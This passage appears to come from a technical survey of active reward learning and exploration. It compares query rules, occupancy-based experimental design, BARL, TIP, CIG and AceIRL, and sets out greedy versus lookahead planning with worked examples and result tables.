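Bajgar and colleagues tested the rules with a simulated expert in three kinds of grid environment, using 16 random instances of each. In the jail environment, the goal had a reward of 100, ordinary cells had a penalty of 1, and three types of obstacle had unknown penalties of up to 100. In the other two environments, every cell had its own unknown reward.

| Grid | Answer to each query | Result |
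|---|---|---|
| 6×6 with a jail | whole demonstration | Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG learned an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 instances; action entropy asked only in the jail |
| 10×10, two possible start states | one label | νPAC-EIG reached zero regret by query 50; Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR had higher regret |
| 8×8, any start state | one label | Reward-EIG, the regret-based rule and ActiveVaR performed about equally, ahead of the 2009 rule, action entropy and random choice |

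By query 50 on the 10×10 grid, νPAC-EIG had also met the PAC standard with $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$. Plain PAC-EIG did only about as well there as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, so Bajgar and colleagues credit the occupancy weighting for the improvement. The experiment shows that it helps to ignore states the robot will not visit. But they did not test Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR with the same weighting, so the experiment provides little evidence that regret is a better target than reward. On the 8×8 grid, where the robot could start anywhere, the two targets led to similar results.

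The shorter paper compared whole demonstrations with single labels. Demonstrations taught the learner more for the same number of queries, but on random grids single labels did better for the same number of expert actions, because the learner could request each one where it was most useful. In the jail environment the difference mostly disappeared, since a few state-action pairs held nearly all the information.

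The simulated experts followed the Boltzmann model exactly, and the learner was given their $\beta$, so these experiments compare the rules under ideal conditions. Brown and colleagues also used human demonstrations in a simple driving game, but they had no true reward to measure the result against. They observed that ActiveVaR queried rarer situations as the number of initial demonstrations grew.

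### Choosing between actions, rewards and regret

AMF seeks information about the expert's actions, which requires the fewest assumptions. The learner needs no planner, no transition probabilities and no theory of why the expert acts as it does, so it can work with camera images and in a real kitchen. But it may use queries on harmless differences between actions. If the expert always pushes a door with the left hand out of habit, learning which hand it uses counts as a full bit of information.

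A reward model may mistake such a habit for a preference. With $\beta=4$, ten pushes with the left hand are about 850 times as probable if that hand is better by 1 as if both hands are equally good. The learner would conclude that using the right hand is a serious mistake. Regret measured under the inferred reward tracks the true loss of reward only if the expert acts consistently when the choice matters and varies its actions when it doesn't.

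Even with the right model, PAC-EIG tracks loss only roughly, because it puts a mistake that loses 0.02 in the same category as one that loses 100. The expert's noise separates them somewhat. If the learner doesn't know which of two actions is better, and $\beta=4$, a label provides 0.001 bits when the difference is 0.02, 0.87 bits when it is 1, and 0.996 bits when it is 2. The gain can't exceed 1 bit, so differences of 2 and 100 score almost the same. ActiveVaR, which measures the loss itself, would score the second 50 times higher.

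For a small problem with known dynamics, such as routing a robot around a mapped warehouse, the regret-based rules seem preferable, and occupancy weighting is worth including. These rules are harder to apply to a household robot, which would have to solve a planning problem for every sampled reward while knowing the dynamics only from demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues also leave continuous states to future work. Other methods drop the assumption of known dynamics by letting the learner plan its own exploratory trajectories.

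## Trajectories the learner plans itself

In AMF's criterion, the expert's occupancy determines how much each state matters. A learner that moves through the environment to collect data also has its own occupancy, which determines how much data it gets in each state. The learner can change this occupancy by changing its policy, so choosing a policy amounts to designing an experiment.

### Occupancy as an experimental design

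In classical optimal design, the experimenter can perform any experiment $x$ from a list. A design is a distribution $d(x)$ that gives the fraction of the budget to spend on each one. If experiment $x$ measures $\phi(x)^\top\theta$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the information per measurement is the matrix

$$M(d)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_x d(x)\,\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top.$$

The experimenter then reduces this matrix to a single number. D-design maximises $\log\det M(d)$, which for normal distributions corresponds to information gain. A-design minimises the trace of $M(d)^{-1}$, which is the total variance of the estimates. Working with fractions instead of whole numbers of experiments makes both problems convex, so any locally best design is also the best overall.

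A robot can't choose any distribution it likes, because it has to travel between states. Mutný, Janik and Krause (2022), in *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, show that the feasible designs are exactly the occupancy measures. Let $d_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. Starting from the known distribution of starting states, these probabilities must satisfy the flow constraints

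$$\sum_a d_t(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}d_{t-1}(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

This is the conservation law for occupancies, applied to each step separately. The constraints are linear, so the optimisation remains convex. Dividing each state-action occupancy in the solution by the total for its state at that step gives a policy.

This also makes the problem much smaller. With ten states, four actions and 20 steps, there can be up to $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, trajectories. But a trajectory's information matrix is a sum over the state-action pairs it visits, so the learner only has to choose $10\times4\times20=800$ numbers.

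### A distant room

Suppose a robot has to measure one quantity in a near room and another in a far room, with equal noise in both. Each episode lasts five steps and begins in the near room. The only route to the far room is a corridor with nothing to measure. Under D-design, the best plan maximises the product of the two rooms' average visit counts.

| Plan | Average visits per episode (near, corridor, far) | Product |
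|---|---|---|
| Stay in the near room | 5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Go straight to the far room | 1, 1, 3 | 3 |
| Leave after two steps in the near room | 2, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Go straight there in 5/8 of episodes, otherwise stay | 2.5, 0.625, 1.875 | 4.69 |
| Divide the time equally, if the robot could jump between rooms | 2.5, 0, 2.5 | 6.25 |

The best feasible plan mixes two kinds of episode, which wastes fewer steps in the corridor than visiting both rooms equally in every episode. At this optimum, an extra reading in the far room would be worth a third more than one in the near room, but the robot still visits the far room less often because it takes more steps to reach.

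Mutný and colleagues find such plans with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which turns the design problem into a series of ordinary planning problems:

1. Start with any policy and compute its occupancy.
2. Calculate how much an extra visit to each state would improve the objective, and treat this as a reward.
3. Plan the policy with the highest return under that reward.
4. Mix the new policy into the old one in the best proportion, and repeat.

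In the example, the reward for a visit is 1 divided by the current average number of visits to that room. If the robot initially plans to leave after two steps, each room has a reward of 1/2. Staying in the near room would then earn 2.5 and going straight to the far room would earn 2, so the algorithm adds some episodes of staying. At the optimum, the reward is 0.4 in the near room and 0.533 in the far room. Staying and going straight to the far room then both earn exactly 2, and no other plan earns more.

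Occupancy can play both roles in the same calculation. Suppose the expert's tasks give the near room's quantity a weight of 0.9 and the far room's a weight of 0.1, and the learner minimises the weighted sum of the two variances. The learner then goes to the far room in 35% of episodes, compared with 67% if the weights are equal.

### Adapting to what the robot has visited

Repeating the optimal policy does not guarantee the optimal mix of data. If the robot draws its plan at random for each episode, there is about a 5% chance that it spends the first three episodes in the near room and learns nothing about the far room. Mutný and colleagues therefore recompute the policy after every episode, based on the states the robot has visited. They prove that, with a suitably smoothed objective, the gap to the optimal design then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic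 factors.

In their grid simulations, the adaptive versions came close to the optimum much faster than a repeated policy did. They also simulated a drone survey of African trees and a drug study limited to five blood samples per patient, with a minimum time between samples. The adaptive versions worked well in the tree survey. In the drug study, simply cycling through the mixture's policies in the right proportions worked very well.

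All of this requires known transition probabilities, since the learner otherwise doesn't know which occupancies are feasible. When the transitions are themselves what the learner wants to discover, *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proposes as the ideal design the occupancy $\mu^*$ that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a,h}\log\mu_h(s,a),$$

where $h$ is the step. The logarithm heavily penalises leaving any state-action pair almost unvisited. As in the two-room example, no policy can do better than a fixed total at the optimum. If each visit earns $1/\mu^*_h(s,a)$, every policy earns at most the number of terms in the sum. This ensures that the data cover the states any policy might need, but it also spends effort on states that a good policy would never enter.

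### Information about the optimal trajectory

Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid those irrelevant states by making the optimal trajectory the target. In their problem there is no expert. The learner knows the reward but not the transitions, and it wants to find a good policy from as few observed transitions as possible. If $\tau^*$ is the trajectory of an optimal policy, observing the next state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ provides

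$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\tau^*}(s,a)=\mathcal{H}(\tau^*\mid D)-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathcal{H}(\tau^*\mid D,s,a,s')\big].$$

Suppose the learner knows that the kitchen gives a reward but not which of two doors in the hall leads there. It also doesn't know which of two doors in the pantry leads to a cellar. Trying a door in either room provides one bit about the transitions. Only the door in the hall affects the optimal trajectory, so it scores one bit and the pantry door scores zero. (The paper defines $\tau^*$ as a list of states, which would be the same whichever door leads to the kitchen. The calculation needs the actions too, and the definition in the follow-up paper includes them.)

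The entropy of a whole trajectory is hard to compute, so Mehta and colleagues use the symmetry of mutual information, as BALD does:

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\tau^*}(s,a)=\mathcal{H}(s'\mid s,a,D)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^*}\big[\mathcal{H}(s'\mid s,a,D,\tau^*)\big].$$

Their algorithm, BARL (Bayesian Active Reinforcement Learning), models the transitions with Gaussian processes and estimates the score as follows:

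1. Draw several possible transition functions from the learner's current beliefs.
2. In each one, plan a trajectory that is close to optimal.
3. Add each trajectory's transitions to the data as if they were exact observations, and calculate how much this reduces the uncertainty about $s'$.
4. Average the reductions, and query the pair $(s,a)$ with the highest average.

If one of two sampled trajectories passes close to the candidate state and cuts the variance of $s'$ to a sixteenth, it contributes 2 bits. If the other passes far away and contributes nothing, the score is 1 bit. The samples therefore replace the expert's occupancy used in AMF, and the learner gets them without reweighting old demonstrations.

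BARL assumes that the learner can query any state. This is reasonable for a slow simulator, and Mehta and colleagues give the example of nuclear fusion research, where simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take an hour. The assumption doesn't suit a robot, which would have to get to the state first.

On five simulated control problems, BARL needed between about 3 and 325 times fewer transitions than PETS, a method that uses an ensemble of neural networks. Much of that difference comes from BARL's Gaussian process model. Compared with a learner that used the same kind of model but acted only to earn reward, BARL needed 1.8 to 3.7 times fewer transitions on four problems. On the fifth, controlling plasma pressure, BARL needed 96 transitions and the simpler learner 36.

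### Planning an informative path

The follow-up by Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022), *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, drops the assumption that any state can be queried. The new algorithm, TIP (Trajectory Information Planning), plans a sequence of actions from the robot's current state. If $S'$ stands for all the next states the robot would observe along the way, TIP maximises

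$$\mathcal{I}(S';\tau^*\mid D)=\mathcal{H}(S'\mid D)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^*}\big[\mathcal{H}(S'\mid D,\tau^*)\big].$$

The robot takes the first action, adds the observed transition to its data, then plans again. The formula treats the observations jointly, so it accounts for overlap between them, as with the labels from the heavy door.

The table shows the median number of transitions, over five runs, that each method needed to match a controller with access to the true dynamics. All the methods used Gaussian processes.

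| Problem | TIP | Sum of separate gains | Information about all transitions | Reward only | BARL (can query any state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 36 | 46 | 21 |
| Cart-pole | 131 | 141 | 161 | 201 | 111 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 76 | 276 | 76 | 186 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 |
| Robot arm | 251 | over 400 | over 1,000 | 751 | 251 |

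The method in the second column uses the same target as TIP but ignores overlap between observations, and the method in the third uses the same planner as TIP with a different target. TIP beat both on every problem, although its lead on cart-pole was small. It also beat BARL on the two plasma problems, even though BARL had freer access to the states. Mehta and colleagues suggest this is because BARL only scores a random sample of queries and picks the best, while TIP searches more thoroughly.

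These problems have at most ten state dimensions, and Gaussian processes become impractical for much larger ones. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, replace them with an ensemble of five neural networks. At each step of an imagined trajectory, their method measures how much the networks disagree about the next state and subtracts the part of that disagreement that earlier steps have already covered. The reward at step $t$ is

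$$r_t=\log\!\big(K_{tt}+\rho-\mathbf{k}_t^\top\tilde{\mathbf K}_{<t}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t\big),$$

where $K_{tt}$ is the disagreement at that step, $\rho$ is the noise level, $\mathbf{k}_t$ measures how similar the disagreement is to that at earlier steps, and $\tilde{\mathbf K}_{<t}$ covers the earlier steps, with noise included. If the disagreement is 4 and the noise level is 1, the first step earns $\log 5\approx1.61$. A second step where the networks disagree in exactly the same way earns only $\log(5-16/5)\approx0.59$.

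Learning which of an ensemble's five networks is right yields at most $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits, so a single observation could provide all the available information. CIG avoids this by comparing only the total disagreement at each pair of steps, rather than the disagreement in every dimension. Without this change, exploration in a simulated maze stalled early.

CIG had the highest average score over twelve simulated tasks. The closest comparison is Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble but ignores overlap. CIG completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore in one maze of connected rooms, but Plan2Explore reached full coverage first on an easy manipulation task. However, CIG targets transitions in general and lacks TIP's focus on the task, so a robot using it would still try the pantry doors.

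### Exploring to find out what the expert wants

BARL and TIP need to know the reward. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a learner that knows neither the reward nor the transitions, but gets the expert's recommended action in each state it visits. As in DAgger, the learner's policy determines which states the expert labels, but here the learner chooses that policy to gain information. In the work of Bajgar and colleagues, the expert produces the trajectory instead.

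The learner has to explore because recommendations alone can mislead it. In one example, four paths lead to different objects, and the expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer carrots, or it may prefer a treasure on another path but recommend the carrot because the treasure is almost impossible to reach. The learner can distinguish these explanations only by finding out how hard the paths are.

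The AceIRL algorithm calculates a margin of error for each reward estimate, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. It doesn't use a prior or measure information in bits. The greedy version plans a path through the states with the largest margins. The full version instead predicts how much the next batch of episodes would shrink the margins, and considers only policies that might still be optimal. This planning problem is again convex.

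Suppose two equally important states have had 16 and 25 visits, so their margins are proportional to 0.25 and 0.20, and the learner has 50 more visits to make. If it sends them all to the more uncertain state, the larger margin is still 0.20. If it sends 30 to the first state and 20 to the second, both margins fall to about 0.15.

Lindner and colleagues prove that both versions need at most on the order of

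$$\frac{H^5R_{\max}^2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithms, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. This matches their bound for a learner that can query any state. The full version also has a second bound, which is smaller when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others.

Having to travel increased the number of samples needed in the simulation with four paths. The full version needed about 10,800 to reach a moderate level of regret, while methods that could query any state needed 1,600 to 1,900. With 50 episodes between updates, random exploration needed 17,800 and the greedy version 24,200. With 200 episodes between updates, the greedy version needed 52,000. On three smaller problems, where the learner updated its plan after every episode, all the exploration strategies performed similarly.

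A learner might also be able to change the expert's environment. If the expert in the toy world always goes to the kitchen, locking the kitchen would show whether it prefers the pantry to the hall. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that chooses among transition dynamics. Active choice replaces the number of available dynamics in the paper's bound with a dimension $d_U$, which helps when there are more dynamics than $d_U$. Some uncertainty about the reward remains however often the expert acts under the available dynamics, and only a different set of dynamics can reduce it.

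### Greedy choice and lookahead

In the two-room example, a learner that looks only one step ahead never reaches the far room, because another reading in the near room always provides some information and a step into the corridor provides none. If both quantities and the noise have variance 1, the learner gains 1.29 bits in a five-step episode by staying, but would gain 1.58 bits by leaving after two steps.

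Greedy choice fails here because the corridor's only value is that it leads to the far room. Submodularity is not the problem. Readings in each room have diminishing returns, so a greedy learner that could jump between the rooms would do well.

In principle, the learner could plan perfectly by treating its beliefs as part of the state. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) writes the value of an information state $z$ as

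$$V_t(z)=\max_u\big\{r(z,u)+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(z')\mid z,u]\big\},$$

where $r$ is the information gained from action $u$ and $z'$ is the next information state. There are usually far too many possible beliefs to solve this exactly, so the method plans a limited number of steps, takes the first one, updates its beliefs and plans again. In the two-room example, planning two steps ahead is enough to get the robot through the corridor. The learner can also include other limits on its movement in the state, such as its remaining battery charge, as *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) does with budgets.

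How far ahead a learner needs to look depends on the problem. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) tested learners that had to identify the right model of an environment whose behaviour depended on past actions. In all four test environments, the expected information gain of the first action was exactly zero. Greedy selection reliably found an informative sequence in only two of them. In a third, success depended on the order in which the program listed the actions. In the fourth, the learner had to pull two levers in sequence and neither provided any information alone, so greedy selection always failed. Searching all sequences of sufficient length worked every time.

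The time a full search takes grows exponentially with the length of the sequences, and the search is not always worthwhile. Exploring at random worked about as well in those four environments, because the informative sequences were only two to four actions long. Murjani and Patel then tested corridors of increasing length. With an eight-step sequence and five attempts, the planned experiment typically gave odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the right model, while random exploration left the odds nearly even.

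A learner that requests whole demonstrations doesn't have to plan such routes. The expert walks through the corridor as part of the task, and AMF's score for the demonstration includes whatever lies beyond the corridor. Each request also starts over, so one demonstration never has to put the robot in position for the next.
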